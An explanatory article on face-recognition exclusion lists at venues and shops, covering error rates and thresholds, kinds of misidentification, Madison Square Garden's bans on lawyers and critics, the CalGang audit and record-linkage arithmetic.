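# Exclusion lists built from social media and database records, and how often they identify the wrong person

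## How a camera alert is made and the errors it can contain

An exclusion list is a list of people whom a venue or shop means to refuse, remove or ban. Casinos list cheats and card counters, shops list thieves, and arenas list people who have threatened a performer. Without software, a list depends on guards remembering faces. The New Zealand supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island complained in its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) that a banned customer can return when the guard who knows their face is off shift. Face recognition removes that limit by comparing everyone who passes a camera at the door with every photograph on file. The set of faces that the software searches is called the watchlist, and it can also include people whom nobody wants to exclude, such as a casino's biggest spenders.

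Operators get the names on these lists in several ways. Some grocers share their records of shoplifters with competing stores nearby, casinos exchange lists of banned players, and some people with a gambling addiction ask casinos to list them, according to *Use Cases*, a chapter in a 2024 study by the US National Academies. Other operators collect names from company websites, social-media posts and the membership pages of groups. In every case, the software only compares faces and does not check whether a person belongs on the list.

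### From a name to a confrontation

In this invented example, an arena has decided to refuse entry to the organisers of a protest group that interrupted a concert in the spring. An employee in the security office finds Clare Denham's name among the organisers on the group's public page. The face recognition software needs a photograph, so the employee takes one from the website of the dental practice where Clare works and uploads it to the watchlist with a note of the reason. Adding a photograph to the watchlist is called enrolment. In October Clare arrives with a valid ticket. A camera films her at the entrance, the software finds a strong enough resemblance to the enrolled photograph, and a guard's phone shows the two pictures together. The guard asks for identification, reads the name and turns her away.

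Foodstuffs North Island's stores follow the same steps with stricter controls. Staff enrol only people whom the store's own security cameras filmed during an incident, such as an assault or the theft of high-value goods, and they may not enrol anyone under 18. Two trained employees must confirm that the person meets the criteria and that the image is good enough. When an alert comes, two employees must agree that the faces are "reasonably identical" before anyone acts. The system deletes the faces of unmatched shoppers within 60 seconds. Since the photograph and the evidence of misconduct come from the same footage, a store can enrol someone without ever learning their name. The invented arena started with a name and had to find a photograph to match it, a step where mistakes are much easier to make.

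Alerts vary in how much information they give the guard. In another New Zealand supermarket trial, each alert included a name, the time, the store, the camera image and a label, either "High Risk" or "Extreme Threat", according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*. Reading "Extreme Threat" before comparing the two faces presumably puts a guard in a different frame of mind than reading only "possible match".

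### Templates, scores and thresholds

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US legislators, lists three steps that the software takes between the camera and the guard's phone: detection, feature extraction and comparison. Detection finds a face in the video frame. The software then crops and shrinks the face, typically to a square between 112 and 256 pixels wide, which is too coarse to show skin pores. A neural network (a program whose settings come from training on many labelled faces) turns this image into a list of numbers called a template. Training pushes the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people, whatever the light or angle.

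The software compares two templates by treating them as points in a space with many dimensions and measuring the distance or angle between them. It converts this measurement into a similarity score, where a higher number means more alike. No two photographs of a face are identical, so a face never matches exactly, as a password does, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert. Police investigators often search without a threshold and receive a ranked list of lookalikes, whether or not the person is in the database. An arena needs a threshold because without one the system would raise an alert for every visitor.

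Each developer uses its own scale, so the score should not be read as a probability. Slides by Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition tests at the US standards agency NIST, show a score of 6803.72 from one company's algorithm and 0.4118 from another's, both of which counted as strong matches. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) warns against treating scores as a "percentage match". Foodstuffs North Island nevertheless describes its threshold as an "accuracy level of 93%", up from 90 percent after advice from the privacy regulator and an independent evaluator. Raising the threshold makes the system stricter, but a 93 percent threshold does not mean that an alert has a 93 percent chance of being right.

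Low scores can also mislead. A blurred picture of Clare may score as poorly against her own passport photograph as a stranger's would, so the quality of the watchlist picture matters a good deal. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US committee of forensic scientists, recommends photographs that meet the standard for passports or police mugshots, and more than one per person where possible. A picture cropped from a group photograph on social media will often fall short of that standard.

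### One face against one, and one face against many

Checking visitors against a watchlist is a different task from verifying those who use their faces as tickets, as some venues allow. People sometimes cite the reliability of these ticketing systems in defence of watchlists. In one-to-one verification, such as unlocking a phone, a person claims an identity and the software compares her face only with that person's photograph. In a one-to-many search, the visitor claims no identity and the software compares her face with every entry. Some identity checks also use one-to-many searches. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Traveler Verification Service at US airports is one-to-many because it checks passengers by searching a database of existing photographs.

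Who stands in front of the camera matters more. Most passengers at a boarding gate are people the system expects, and the usual error is a failure to match one of them, who then has to try again or show a passport. At the door of a casino or a supermarket, hardly anyone is on the watchlist, so nearly every search should return no match. People who are not in the database are the main source of false matches, according to the National Academies. If the arena's watchlist has 500 photographs and Clare is not in any of them, she passes without an alert only if all 500 comparisons score below the threshold.

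### Three error rates

Engineers measure these failures separately. The false match rate (FMR) applies to single comparisons. To calculate it, testers compare many pairs of photographs of two different people and count the share that score at or above the threshold. If one pair in 10,000 does, the FMR is 0.01 percent. The slides in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) specify pairs of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity. These pairs make the test harder, since almost any software can tell a young man from an old woman.

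The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches that return a match, counting only searches of people who are not on the watchlist. If 1,000 unlisted visitors walk in and one sets off an alert, the FPIR is 0.1 percent. Each search compares a face with every entry on the watchlist, so the FPIR is higher than the FMR and grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, according to a technical note from NIST.

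The false negative identification rate (FNIR) measures the opposite error. It is the share of searches of listed people's faces that fail to find them on the list. If ten listed people walk in and three don't trigger an alert, the FNIR is 30 percent. An operator cannot calculate this rate from its own logs, because they don't show who was missed. To measure it, OSAC recommends adding volunteers to the list and having them walk past the camera in the crowd.

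Both identification rates depend on the threshold. Suppose that 10 listed people and 1,000 unlisted visitors enter the arena on one evening, and that the software scores faces from 0 to 1. With invented scores, the same crowd might give these results:

| Threshold | Listed people found | FNIR | False alerts | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 9 of 10 | 10% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 7 of 10 | 30% | 1 | 0.1% |
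| 0.80 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

Going from 0.75 to 0.80 gets rid of the last false alert and lets two more listed people in. There is no way round this by choosing the number more cleverly. In this crowd one unlisted visitor scores 0.79 and one listed person scores 0.78, so any threshold that catches the listed person also flags the stranger. Better software or a better photograph might pull the two scores apart; the threshold can only decide which mistake the arena makes. (The zero in the bottom row is also less comforting than it looks. It takes thousands or tens of thousands of passers-by to measure a low FPIR.)

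Real deployments produce few alerts for the number of faces they process. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports that cameras in 25 supermarkets made 225,972,004 face scans over seven months of 2024. The scans led to 1,742 alerts, about one for every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts, leaving 534 unconfirmed. Dividing 534 by the number of scans does not give the FPIR for a visitor, because the cameras scanned the same shopper many times. Some of the unconfirmed alerts may also have been correct, since staff can reject a correct match.

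Staff approached the wrong person nine times during the trial and asked two of those people to leave, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. Counts of mistaken identity leave out people the system correctly matched to entries that staff should never have made.

### Four ways to stop the wrong person

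The arena could have made any of the following four mistakes about Clare Denham, and they would look much the same to her, standing at the entrance with a guard in front of her.

A listing error occurs when someone is put on an exclusion list without meeting the list's own rule. Suppose an arena bans a group's organisers, and an employee lists a woman who only joined the group's page to ask about a meeting. The software matches her photograph correctly and the guard stops the right person, but she should not have been on the list. Something similar seems to have happened to Byron Long, 66. In April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told him he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods. *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), on the blog SmarterArticles, reports that security footage showed he had bought and paid for a £7 packet of cat treats on the visit in question. A listing error is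 different from an objectionable rule. When Madison Square Garden in New York turned away lawyers whose firms were suing it, the argument was mostly about whether a venue should have such a rule at all.

Or there may be two Clare Denhams. One did organise the protest, but the employee attached the dentist's photograph to her entry. By its own standards, the arena was right to list the name, but it has the wrong face on file. Correcting this means replacing the photograph, whereas correcting a listing error means deleting the entry. Large official collections also contain conflicting records. NIST found that about 0.2 percent of the 349,746 people in a gallery of border-crossing photographs had different sexes recorded for different photographs, because of either a typing error or a change in what the person reported. These conflicts show that records can disagree even when officials took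 the photographs themselves, though they don't prove that any photograph showed the wrong person.

In another version, Clare is not on the watchlist. The arena has listed a woman called Joanne Pike, Clare looks like her, and the software gives the pair a score of 0.79, above the threshold of 0.75. This is a false match, the only one of the four mistakes that FMR and FPIR measure. Close relatives are especially hard to tell apart. When testers put one sister's photograph among 12 million others and searched with the other sister's, every algorithm they tried returned the first sister as the most similar face. A high enough threshold could still reject her, but it would not help with identical twins, who almost always score as a match.

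The last possibility is that Joanne Pike did walk in, two steps ahead of Clare. The alert is correct, but the guard looks up from the phone and picks the wrong woman. One camera can cover three to five people side by side, and OSAC advises showing operators the whole video frame so that they can find the right person. If the companies' account is right, this mistake happened to Warren Rajah, a customer at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London, in early 2026. Three employees approached him, one glancing back and forth between a phone and his face, and told him to leave. Facewatch, which supplies the system, told the trade magazine Asian Trader that he had never been in its database and that staff had approached the wrong customer.

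Arena guards commonly respond to an alert by asking for identification, which exposes some mistakes but appears to confirm others. If the software or the guard has confused Clare with Joanne Pike, Clare's driving licence will show the mistake. If the arena has put her photograph on the other Clare Denham's entry, or should never have listed her at all, the name on her licence will match the name on the guard's screen and appear to confirm the alert. More accurate software would not help her in either of those two cases.

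Public accounts confuse these mistakes, although they have different remedies. In August 2026 staff at another London branch of Sainsbury's wrongly accused a customer, Matt Arnold, of shoplifting. The company said that employees had mishandled a valid alert, according to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026). An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026), instead attributes the accusation to a misidentification by the system.

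Calling a mistake "human error" also gives little information about its cause. Facewatch used the phrase both for Rajah, whom it had never listed, and for Long, whom staff had told he was barred. Retail Gazette reported in *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026) that Sainsbury's answered questions about Rajah's case by citing a 99.98 percent accuracy rate. OSAC considers it incorrect to describe a live system by a single accuracy figure, because one number cannot express both false alerts and misses. If the 99.98 percent refers to how well the software matches faces, it would be just as high even if every watchlist entry were a mistake.

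## Choosing whom to list from websites, posts and group memberships

Madison Square Garden Entertainment (MSG) runs Madison Square Garden, Radio City Music Hall and the Beacon Theatre in New York. Outsiders probably know more about its exclusion list than about any other in the entertainment business. The information comes from lawsuits, former security staff, a criminal hack and the company itself, and these sources are not equally reliable. A lawsuit contains one side's allegations, and a former employee may have a grudge. A leaked file can prove that somebody at MSG collected a critic's posts, but not that a guard ever stopped the critic.

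### Every lawyer at the firm

The listing of lawyers is the most certain part of this account because MSG admits to it. In a confidential memorandum of 28 July 2022, which became public as a court exhibit that October, the company reserved the right to exclude lawyers who represent its opponents "and other attorneys at their law firms". NYSBA (2023), an interim report by the New York State Bar Association, reprints the memo. MSG gave three reasons: a lawyer at a game might talk to employees about a case, which professional rules forbid; gather evidence outside the court's disclosure procedure; or harm the company's position in some other way. The memo gives no example of a lawyer who had done any of this, and it does not mention face recognition.

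The memo describes a procedure for excluding whole firms. MSG's legal department reviews a lawsuit, considers whether a law against retaliation applies, and then writes to the opposing lawyers, and in some cases to the partners who run their firm, to say that nobody from the firm may come in. The procedure does not require anyone to check what a particular lawyer has done or whether she works on the case.

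In the autumn of 2022, Madison Square Garden Entertainment (MSG) wrote twice to Kelly Conlon's law firm about a suit against one of MSG's restaurants. Late that November, she took her daughter's Girl Scout troop to the Christmas show at Radio City, where guards identified her by name and firm and turned her away. *Beacon Theatre Using Facial Recognition to Ban Lawyers* (Flink, 2023) reports that several other lawyers said they did not know about the ban until guards stopped them. MSG says it notified everyone affected. Both accounts could be true if the letter went to a managing partner who did not pass it on.

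A facial recognition system can enforce a ban on a firm only if someone supplies photographs of the firm's staff. Flink wrote that MSG had apparently taken the photographs from the firms' own websites. In April 2026, Noah Shachtman and Robert Silverman published a fuller account in WIRED, "The Shocking Secrets of Madison Square Garden's Surveillance Machine", drawing on staff and internal documents. They report, according to The A.V. Club's summary, that the work of MSG's security chief includes going through the websites of law firms in dispute with the company and uploading every staff picture he can find. Law firm portraits tend to be sharp, well lit and taken from the front, with a name underneath, so the software probably has a better picture of a junior associate than it would have of most protesters.

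Estimates of how many lawyers MSG listed vary a lot, partly because they count different things:

- New York's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to MSG in January 2023 about reports that the policy affected some 90 firms and thousands of lawyers. That is the number of people the rule covered, not the number of photographs.
- Carlos Avalos, who sued MSG in June 2026 over the theft of its data, alleges that the company took screenshots of more than 1,200 lawyers' photographs, according to Romano (2026), in *MSG Data Breach Lawsuit Could Test Liability for Sports Venues*.
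- Shachtman told Awful Announcing, a sports media site, that one estimate put the number of banned lawyers at 1,500 at its peak.
- MSG itself says it has permanently banned only about 120 people in five years, out of millions of visitors. The figure comes from MSG Entertainment's *Verified Complaint* (2026), the document with which it sued WIRED that July.

Avalos attended a concert at the arena and has no reported inside knowledge. His complaint recounts earlier claims about MSG's surveillance, so his figure of 1,200 may draw on press coverage. Morris (2023) reported in *Madison Square Garden owner James Dolan stands by his decision* that Dolan, who controls MSG, said on television in 2023 that lawyers are "very much welcome" once their lawsuits end. A ban that ends with a lawsuit is not permanent, so the company's figure of 120 presumably leaves out most of the lawyers. The number of people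 MSG would currently stop at the door is unknown.

Dolan compared the arena to a home, where the owner doesn't have to invite in someone who is suing him, and said that MSG used face recognition to enforce this. His explanation had little to do with safety. A spokesperson told Flink that lawsuits create "an inherently adversarial environment" and that the company had to guard against improper disclosure. Larry Hutcher, who represents ticket resellers suing MSG, dismissed that concern: "They're afraid I'm going to discuss the case with a hot dog vendor?" He had held Knicks season tickets for almost 50 years.

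Opponents think MSG uses the ban to deter lawsuits. In a complaint published by the law firm Pollock Cohen (2023), the plaintiffs argue that the company profits from the ban because fewer lawsuits mean lower legal costs. The bar association's working group worried that the ban could deter a lawyer who has already paid thousands of dollars for season tickets from taking a case against MSG. If deterrence is the aim, listing a whole firm makes more sense than listing only the two or three people on the case, because it gives their colleagues a reason to complain to them. This motive is an inference, and MSG denies it.

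MSG lists people because of its legal disputes, not their behaviour. In February 2023 it stopped applying the ban to lawyers in suits against Tao Group Hospitality, a chain of restaurants and clubs, ostensibly because it was looking to sell the chain. Those lawyers were as likely to question an usher as they had been in January. Alan Greenberg, another banned lawyer, grew a beard and wore a cap to see Jerry Seinfeld at the Beacon Theatre in December 2022. MSG later said the disguise had been unnecessary because a court order had led it to take him off the list the week before.

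### Fans who chant, post and print T-shirts

MSG and its former staff give very different accounts of which people other than lawyers are listed. MSG said it keeps images only of people it has banned and people with past misconduct, according to Fortune's *NYC’s Madison Square Garden expels so many critics* (2023). Its complaint against WIRED refers to written protocols for people who have done something specific, usually at a venue, such as getting in without permission, stealing or fighting. A list limited to such people would be much like the one Foodstuffs North Island's supermarkets keep.

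In a lawsuit filed in September 2025, Donald Ingrasselino, a former vice president in MSG's security department, alleges that his superiors ordered him to go through people's Social Security numbers, family photographs and tax records to "target personal enemies of the Company". The targets he names include employees, vendors and the New York State Liquor Authority, according to *How MSG became Maximum Spy Garden under Knicks owner James Dolan* (Silverman, 2025). A summary of the complaint from his lawyers, on Mondaq, adds that he objected repeatedly and lost his job for it.

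MSG calls the allegations baseless and accuses the lawyers of trying to extort a payoff. Ingrasselino was senior enough to know about what he alleges, but he also has an interest in winning his wrongful dismissal claim. According to Law360's *Ingrasselino v. Madison Square Garden Entertainment Corp. et al*, the two sides were still fighting in January 2026 over whether his lawyer could stay on the case, so his account had not yet been tested at trial.

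Internal messages partly support the idea that staff looked into people for what they said. EssentiallySports reported that WIRED's reporters obtained chats in which security staff discussed "workups" on fans who had chanted against Dolan. A workup appears to be a background check that produces a file, and it doesn't necessarily lead to a ban. Shachtman also described a 14-year-old in Colorado who posted something about the team's owner or the arena that MSG's security office took as a threat. The office had local police visit him at home, and Shachtman saw a text message in which a staff member later wrote that at least they had scared him.

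One man seems to have been put on the watchlist because of a joke. A graphic designer who had made a "Ban Dolan" T-shirt some years earlier went to a concert at Radio City, where guards told him that he could never enter an MSG venue again. The A.V. Club reports that he had not been to one in decades. If that is right, the picture the software matched is very unlikely to have come from the arena's own cameras, and somebody must have looked for his face elsewhere, though nobody has explained where. The case also suggests how long an entry can last when no one has a reason to remove it.

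According to WIRED, a group of executives nominates faces for MSG's watchlist and gives each one a priority score. MSG has used some form of face recognition since 2018, and its current software, from eConnect, dates from 2023. Cameras on the metal detectors film people while they queue. Depending on the watchlist entry, guards may turn a matched visitor away, give a warning, or let the visitor in and follow at a distance.

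According to Ynetnews' *Inside Madison Square Garden’s surveillance machine*, the scores reflect a person's affiliations and public statements as well as past behaviour. In one internal report that WIRED obtained, staff logged a transgender season-ticket holder's movements on Pride Night second by second, including her trips to the bar and the toilet. Ingrasselino says her offence was socialising with players. Some former staff suspected that her gender identity played a part, which MSG denies. The company later banned her after a legal dispute whose details are not public.

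Dolan defended the system as protection against terrorists and called it "very, very useful for security" in a television interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The Shocking Secrets of MSG’s Surveillance Machine*. Shachtman's sources inside the security department told him that they had tried several times to add the FBI's Most Wanted list, but their superiors had refused. A contractor later added some of those photographs, including one of a hacker in Tehran. New York's police also told WIRED that they send the arena no face recognition data. This makes terrorism a poor explanation for who is on the list, but it doesn't prove that safety is a pretext, since an arena can sensibly watch for people who have thrown punches there without information from the FBI.

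### The file called "Facial Recognition Activists"

In June 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters tricked its way past an MSG employee's login, copied company data and asked for a ransom. Constantin (2026) reported in *ShinyHunters published 45GB of Madison Square Garden data* that the group put 45 gigabytes online after the deadline passed without payment.

The files included a Word document about three people who had criticised the company's cameras: Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, and Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. It listed their backgrounds, social media handles and follower counts, and included quotations and screenshots of their posts. 404 Media's *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition* first reported on the document. According to Cahn's organisation, S.T.O.P.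 (2026), the document was in a folder named "Activists" on an internal site that several employees could open.

The file is stronger evidence that the company collected information on its critics than any former employee's account, because the company's own staff wrote it, but it is weak evidence that the company excluded them. In Fight for the Future's *Madison Square Garden was keeping tabs on facial recognition activists* (2026), Greer attacks the company for profiling critics and for misgendering her in the file, but does not report that anyone put her face on the watchlist or turned her away. Companies routinely keep notes on their public critics for the press office. But MSG also runs cameras that it could use to turn such a file into a ban in a few minutes, and it has used them against other opponents.

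The leak also contained about 40,000 records on performers and other celebrities. Some had risk ratings, with the actor Ben Stiller rated low and the rapper A Boogie Wit da Hoodie rated high, according to Front Office Sports' *MSG Dodges Data-Breach Suits But Lawyer Warns Privacy Fight Isn’t Over* (2026). MSG says that these records belong to customer relations, that only two people in physical security can open the system, and that it keeps records of real security risks elsewhere. Shachtman made a similar point in a radio interview, saying the ratings concerned publicity rather than safety.

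MSG says in its complaint that a risk note can reflect past incidents, doubts about identity, or "the conduct or intensity of an individual's fanbase or associates". A person's entry may therefore depend on what other people did. Shachtman had heard, for example, that the rapper Fat Joe got a "medium risk" rating because of his association with another rapper, Jadakiss, who had criticised Dolan.

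MSG says WIRED's reporting is false. Its lawsuit concerns a later July 2026 article about a field in the same database that recorded some celebrities' sexual orientation. The company says it used the field to invite people to Pride events and never to keep anyone out. West Side Spirit's *MSG Sues Wired Over Story* reports that WIRED stands by the article and calls the suit "baseless and ridiculous".

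### Lists drawn from group ties elsewhere

Airbnb, the home rental company, has gone further than any arena in openly removing people because of the groups they belong to. In August 2017 it closed the accounts of people it believed were booking houses for the Unite the Right rally, a gathering of white nationalists in Charlottesville, Virginia. Airbnb said at the time that it found such users through background checks and tips from its community, and that they had broken a commitment, required of every user, to treat others without regard to race or religion. The company acted on what it expected the users to do, before they had done anything at a rented house.

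Airbnb did so again after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In a safety plan published the following week, it said that it was checking names from the news and the police against its accounts, and that it had banned numerous people who had ties to hate groups or had taken part in the crime. It did not say how many people it had banned on either ground. Two days later it cancelled every booking in the Washington area for the week of the presidential inauguration, whoever had made it. It refunded the guests and paid the hosts, and the cancellations did not put anyone on a list.

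Airbnb also removes people for their personal ties. The technology site Motherboard reported in March 2023, and the company confirmed, that it bans users who are likely to travel with someone it has already banned. Otherwise, a banned guest could have a partner make the booking. But the partner, like Conlon at Radio City, is excluded without having broken any rule.

Thomas Brewster reported in Forbes in April 2018 that the Israeli company Terrogence had built a face database, called Face-Int, from YouTube, Facebook and open and closed online forums. In its marketing, Terrogence mentioned thousands of suspects and tens of thousands of videos and photographs, many of them from terrorist training camps and propaganda. Terrogence aimed the product at security agencies, but it shows that there are few technical obstacles to building a similar list for arenas. A company can collect the pictures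 that a forum's members post of themselves and sell the result as a list.

Monitoring firms find posts by location. Geofeedia, for instance, let its clients draw a shape on a map and read the public posts sent from inside it. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off its access to their data in 2016, after the American Civil Liberties Union's Northern California branch published records showing that the company had marketed the tool to police for following protests. A venue can use such a service to see who is posting outside its doors, but not to determine whether that person is a demonstrator, a journalist or somebody waiting for a bus.

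There is little direct evidence that venues put people on a face watchlist because they belong to an online group. The closest case predates most of the technology. Lee Fang reported in The Intercept in March 2015 that security staff at the Mall of America in Minnesota had used a fake Facebook account to befriend organisers of Black Lives Matter protests and gather their personal details and photographs. The staff did the same things as Clare Denham's invented arena, except that no one has shown they loaded the photographs into face recognition software.

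At MSG, the lawyers are on the list because of an employer's website, and the three activists attracted attention for what they said in public. A lawsuit that Shachtman cites also alleges that managers sent security officers to mingle with pro-Gaza marchers in Midtown Manhattan and report back, which S.T.O.P. condemned as spying on protesters. It is unknown whether any marcher's face was added to the watchlist because of such a report. An operator has little reason to publish why it lists someone, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that the practice is rare.

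### How much membership says about risk

Suppose a protest group has 10,000 members on its public page, and 0.5 percent of them would cause trouble at the arena if they came. A list of the whole group would name 50 people correctly and 9,950 wrongly, before any camera is involved. When an operator lists every member, the share of correct entries equals the share of members who would cause trouble, whatever the group's size.

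Members may well be more dangerous than other visitors, as defenders of such lists will argue. If 0.5 percent of members and 0.05 percent of other visitors would cause trouble, members are ten times as risky, but 199 out of 200 of them are still harmless. The tenfold difference can help security staff decide where to look, but the decision to ban members depends on how many of them would cause trouble.

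An operator can do better by asking for a further sign. How much better depends mainly on how rare the sign is among harmless members. With invented but not unreasonable shares, the same group of 10,000 might give these lists:

| Who goes on the list | Troublemakers | Harmless members | Entries that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| Members who posted about the concert | 45 | 995 | 4% |
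| Members who posted something threatening | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Members who threatened to act at this concert | 15 | 10 | 60% |

Only the last list has more correct names than incorrect ones, and it misses 35 of the 50 people it was meant to include. Setting the face recognition software's threshold involves the same tradeoff, but here a person makes it earlier, when choosing whom to list. The figures also assume that the employee reads the posts correctly, and much of what people write about a basketball team's owner sounds threatening to someone who does not know how fans talk.

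Group membership is weak evidence that someone supports the group. People join a page to argue, to report on the group for a newspaper, or because a friend invited them, and few ever leave. The arena also has to work out who is behind an account name before it can enrol them, which adds more mistakes.

The lawyers are a clearer case, because a firm's website is good evidence that someone works there. Only the inference drawn from that employment is weak. If each of the 90 firms had four lawyers on its case against MSG (again an invented number), 360 of the 1,200 people whose photographs Avalos mentions would be working on those cases, and the other 840 would be their colleagues. Of the 360, the memo's concern applies only to those who would break their profession's rules while attending a hockey game.

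### An audit of alleged gang members

Hardly anyone has checked a private exclusion list entry by entry, but the California State Auditor checked a police list based on similar evidence in *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016). CalGang is a database of people whom police forces across the state suspect of belonging to street gangs or associating with them. It held more than 150,000 names at the time. To add someone, an officer usually needed two signs from a fixed list, which included gang tattoos, gang clothing, spending time with known members and admitting membership. People use most of the same signs to judge a stranger from an Instagram account.

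The auditor's staff asked four police and sheriff's departments for the evidence behind the entries of 100 people. The departments could not show that 13 of them met the criteria. Of the 563 signs recorded against the 100 people, 131, or 23 percent, lacked adequate support. The database also included 42 people who were less than a year old when officers entered them, according to their recorded dates of birth. Officers had entered 28 of these on the stated grounds that they had admitted to being gang members. More than 600 people had records with deletion dates beyond the five-year limit, in many cases by more than a century.

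The entries for babies and the dates in the next century are surely typing errors. They matter because they are the easiest kind of error to find, and evidently nobody had run the one-minute search that would have found them.

A 2017 California law put the state's justice department in charge of the database. In early 2020, news broke that Los Angeles police officers were under investigation for deliberately mislabeling people they had stopped as gang members, a more serious problem than sloppy files. That July the state's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, barred other police forces from using the records that the Los Angeles department had entered. Those records made up about a quarter of the database, which had by then shrunk to about 78,000 people.

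The 13 percent figure does not carry over to arenas. The auditor tested whether the files contained the required evidence, so some of the 13 may really have been gang members, and some of the other 87 may not have been. Police also had written criteria, training, a deletion rule and the prospect of an audit. As far as anyone knows, an arena employee scrolling through a group's page has none of these. The rate at arenas is probably higher, if anything, but nobody has measured it.

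The audit also examined only whether people belonged to a gang, not whether members would go on to commit a crime. In the example of the 10,000 members, suppose a careful review deletes 1,300 entries that lack proof of membership, and all 50 troublemakers stay on the list. The share of correct entries then rises from 0.5 to just under 0.6 percent. The review would benefit the 1,300 people removed but barely improve the list's accuracy, because nearly all of the list's mistakes come from treating a member as a threat.

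### When a group makes a credible threat

A venue should still act on group ties in some situations, such as the Charlottesville rally. The organisers had announced a place and a date, and some of the planned attendees had a record of street violence. During the rally, a man who had marched with one of the white nationalist groups drove a car into a crowd of counter-protesters and killed Heather Heyer. Airbnb's account closures did not prevent the attack, but a company that had rented out the houses anyway would have struggled to justify doing so.

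Whether a low share of correct entries is acceptable depends on how bad the feared event is. Listing everyone in the invented group means accepting 199 wrong exclusions for each right one. If the feared event is a planned shooting, most people would accept that ratio and much higher ones, since missing an evening out is a far smaller harm than being killed. On this reasoning, even a 0.5 percent risk is high enough to justify excluding the whole group. If the feared event is a chant about the owner, wrongly excluding 199 people to keep out one is absurd.

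The argument is weaker in practice because the operator decides how serious the threat is, while other people are harmed by wrong exclusions. The operator therefore has every reason to rate threats highly and little reason to count mistakes. In its memo, MSG expressed fear of lawyers chatting to staff, as one would expect given those incentives. The calculation also leaves out other ways to prevent harm. Bag searches, more guards at one entrance or talking to the police may stop the same attack without anyone having to guess which group members intend harm. These measures also work against attackers whose photographs the arena never found or who belong to no group.

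An arena that learns of a specific threat, such as a plan to storm the stage on a given night, can limit its list to the people who organised it or said they would take part, keep the posts that show this, and delete the entries when the tour leaves town. If staff only want to keep an eye on someone, they can mark the entry that way so that a guard doesn't treat it as a ban. Operators seem most likely to forget the deletion date. The ban on the man with the T-shirt had no end date, whereas MSG's bans on lawyers at least end when the lawsuits do.

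## Linking an online account or a name to the right person

A list built from online posts starts with an account name, and somebody has to decide whose account it is. Engineers call this step identity resolution, which means deciding whether two records, accounts or photographs belong to the same person. In the invented arena example, the employee thought a protest organiser and a dentist were the same woman because both were called Clare Denham.

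The records an arena might compare have little in common. A social media profile has a display name chosen by its owner, a picture and perhaps a town. A ticket purchase has a name, an email address and a billing address, though the name may belong to whoever paid for the whole group. An identity card has a full name, a date of birth and a photograph, while a court record usually has a name and sometimes a birth date. Only the name is common to all four, and on the profile it may be a nickname. An employee therefore tends to rely on the name and a general feeling that the other details fit.

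### Putting a number on the feeling

In 1969 Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, published *Theory for Record Linkage*, which set out a standard way to calculate how likely two records are to belong to the same person. The method compares the records field by field and adds up the evidence, using two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to one person. It is below 1 because people move house, marry and mistype things. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence if the records belong to two different people.

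When two records agree on a field, the match adds log₂(m/u) points to their score, and each point doubles the odds that they belong to the same person. A disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)) points, which is normally a negative number. The Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide*, a manual for the state's immunisation records, gives both formulas. A field that is blank on either record adds no points.

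The British justice ministry publishes Splink, free software for linking records. Its guide, *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, gives typical values. Two records of the same person agree on the date of birth about 98 percent of the time. Two strangers from a population whose ages span 30 years agree about once in 10,000 times. Agreement on a birth date therefore adds 13 points to the match score, and disagreement subtracts between 5 and 6. Agreement on sex adds at most one point, because two strangers agree on it half the time.

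The sum also needs a starting value, which is the chance that two records belong to the same person before anyone compares their fields. People who match records by eye tend to leave this out, and that omission causes most of the problems described later in this section.

Fellegi and Sunter compare the total with two cut-offs. A pair above the upper one is a link, a pair below the lower one is a non-link, and any pair in between is a "possible link" that a person has to examine. They proved that, for any error rates the user accepts, no other rule leaves fewer possible links. The total can also be turned into a probability that the records match, which *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, describes as an easier way to understand the method.

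### The organiser and the dentist

Suppose the organiser is one of a million adults in and around the city. Her profile gives her name and the district where she lives, and a birthday post gives her age. The dental practice's website gives the dentist's name, the address of the surgery and the year she qualified, from which the employee can guess her age. With invented but plausible values, the calculation looks like this:

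| Field | Result | m | u | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (one adult in a million) | | | | −19.9 |
| Surname Denham | agrees | 0.95 | 0.00005 | +14.2 |
| First name Clare | agrees | 0.90 | 0.003 | +8.2 |
| Age, to within five years | agrees | 0.90 | 0.20 | +2.2 |
| District | disagrees | 0.70 | 0.05 | −1.7 |
| Total | | | | +3.0 |

Three points mean odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 89 percent. If the arena wants to be 99 percent sure before it enrols anyone, it needs 6.6 points, so this pair is only a possible link and the employee should keep looking. I suspect few people would, because the name is unusual, the age and city match, and the different district is easy to explain, since many people work outside the district they live in. But if the arena enrols people at 89 percent, about one entry in nine will have the wrong person's face.

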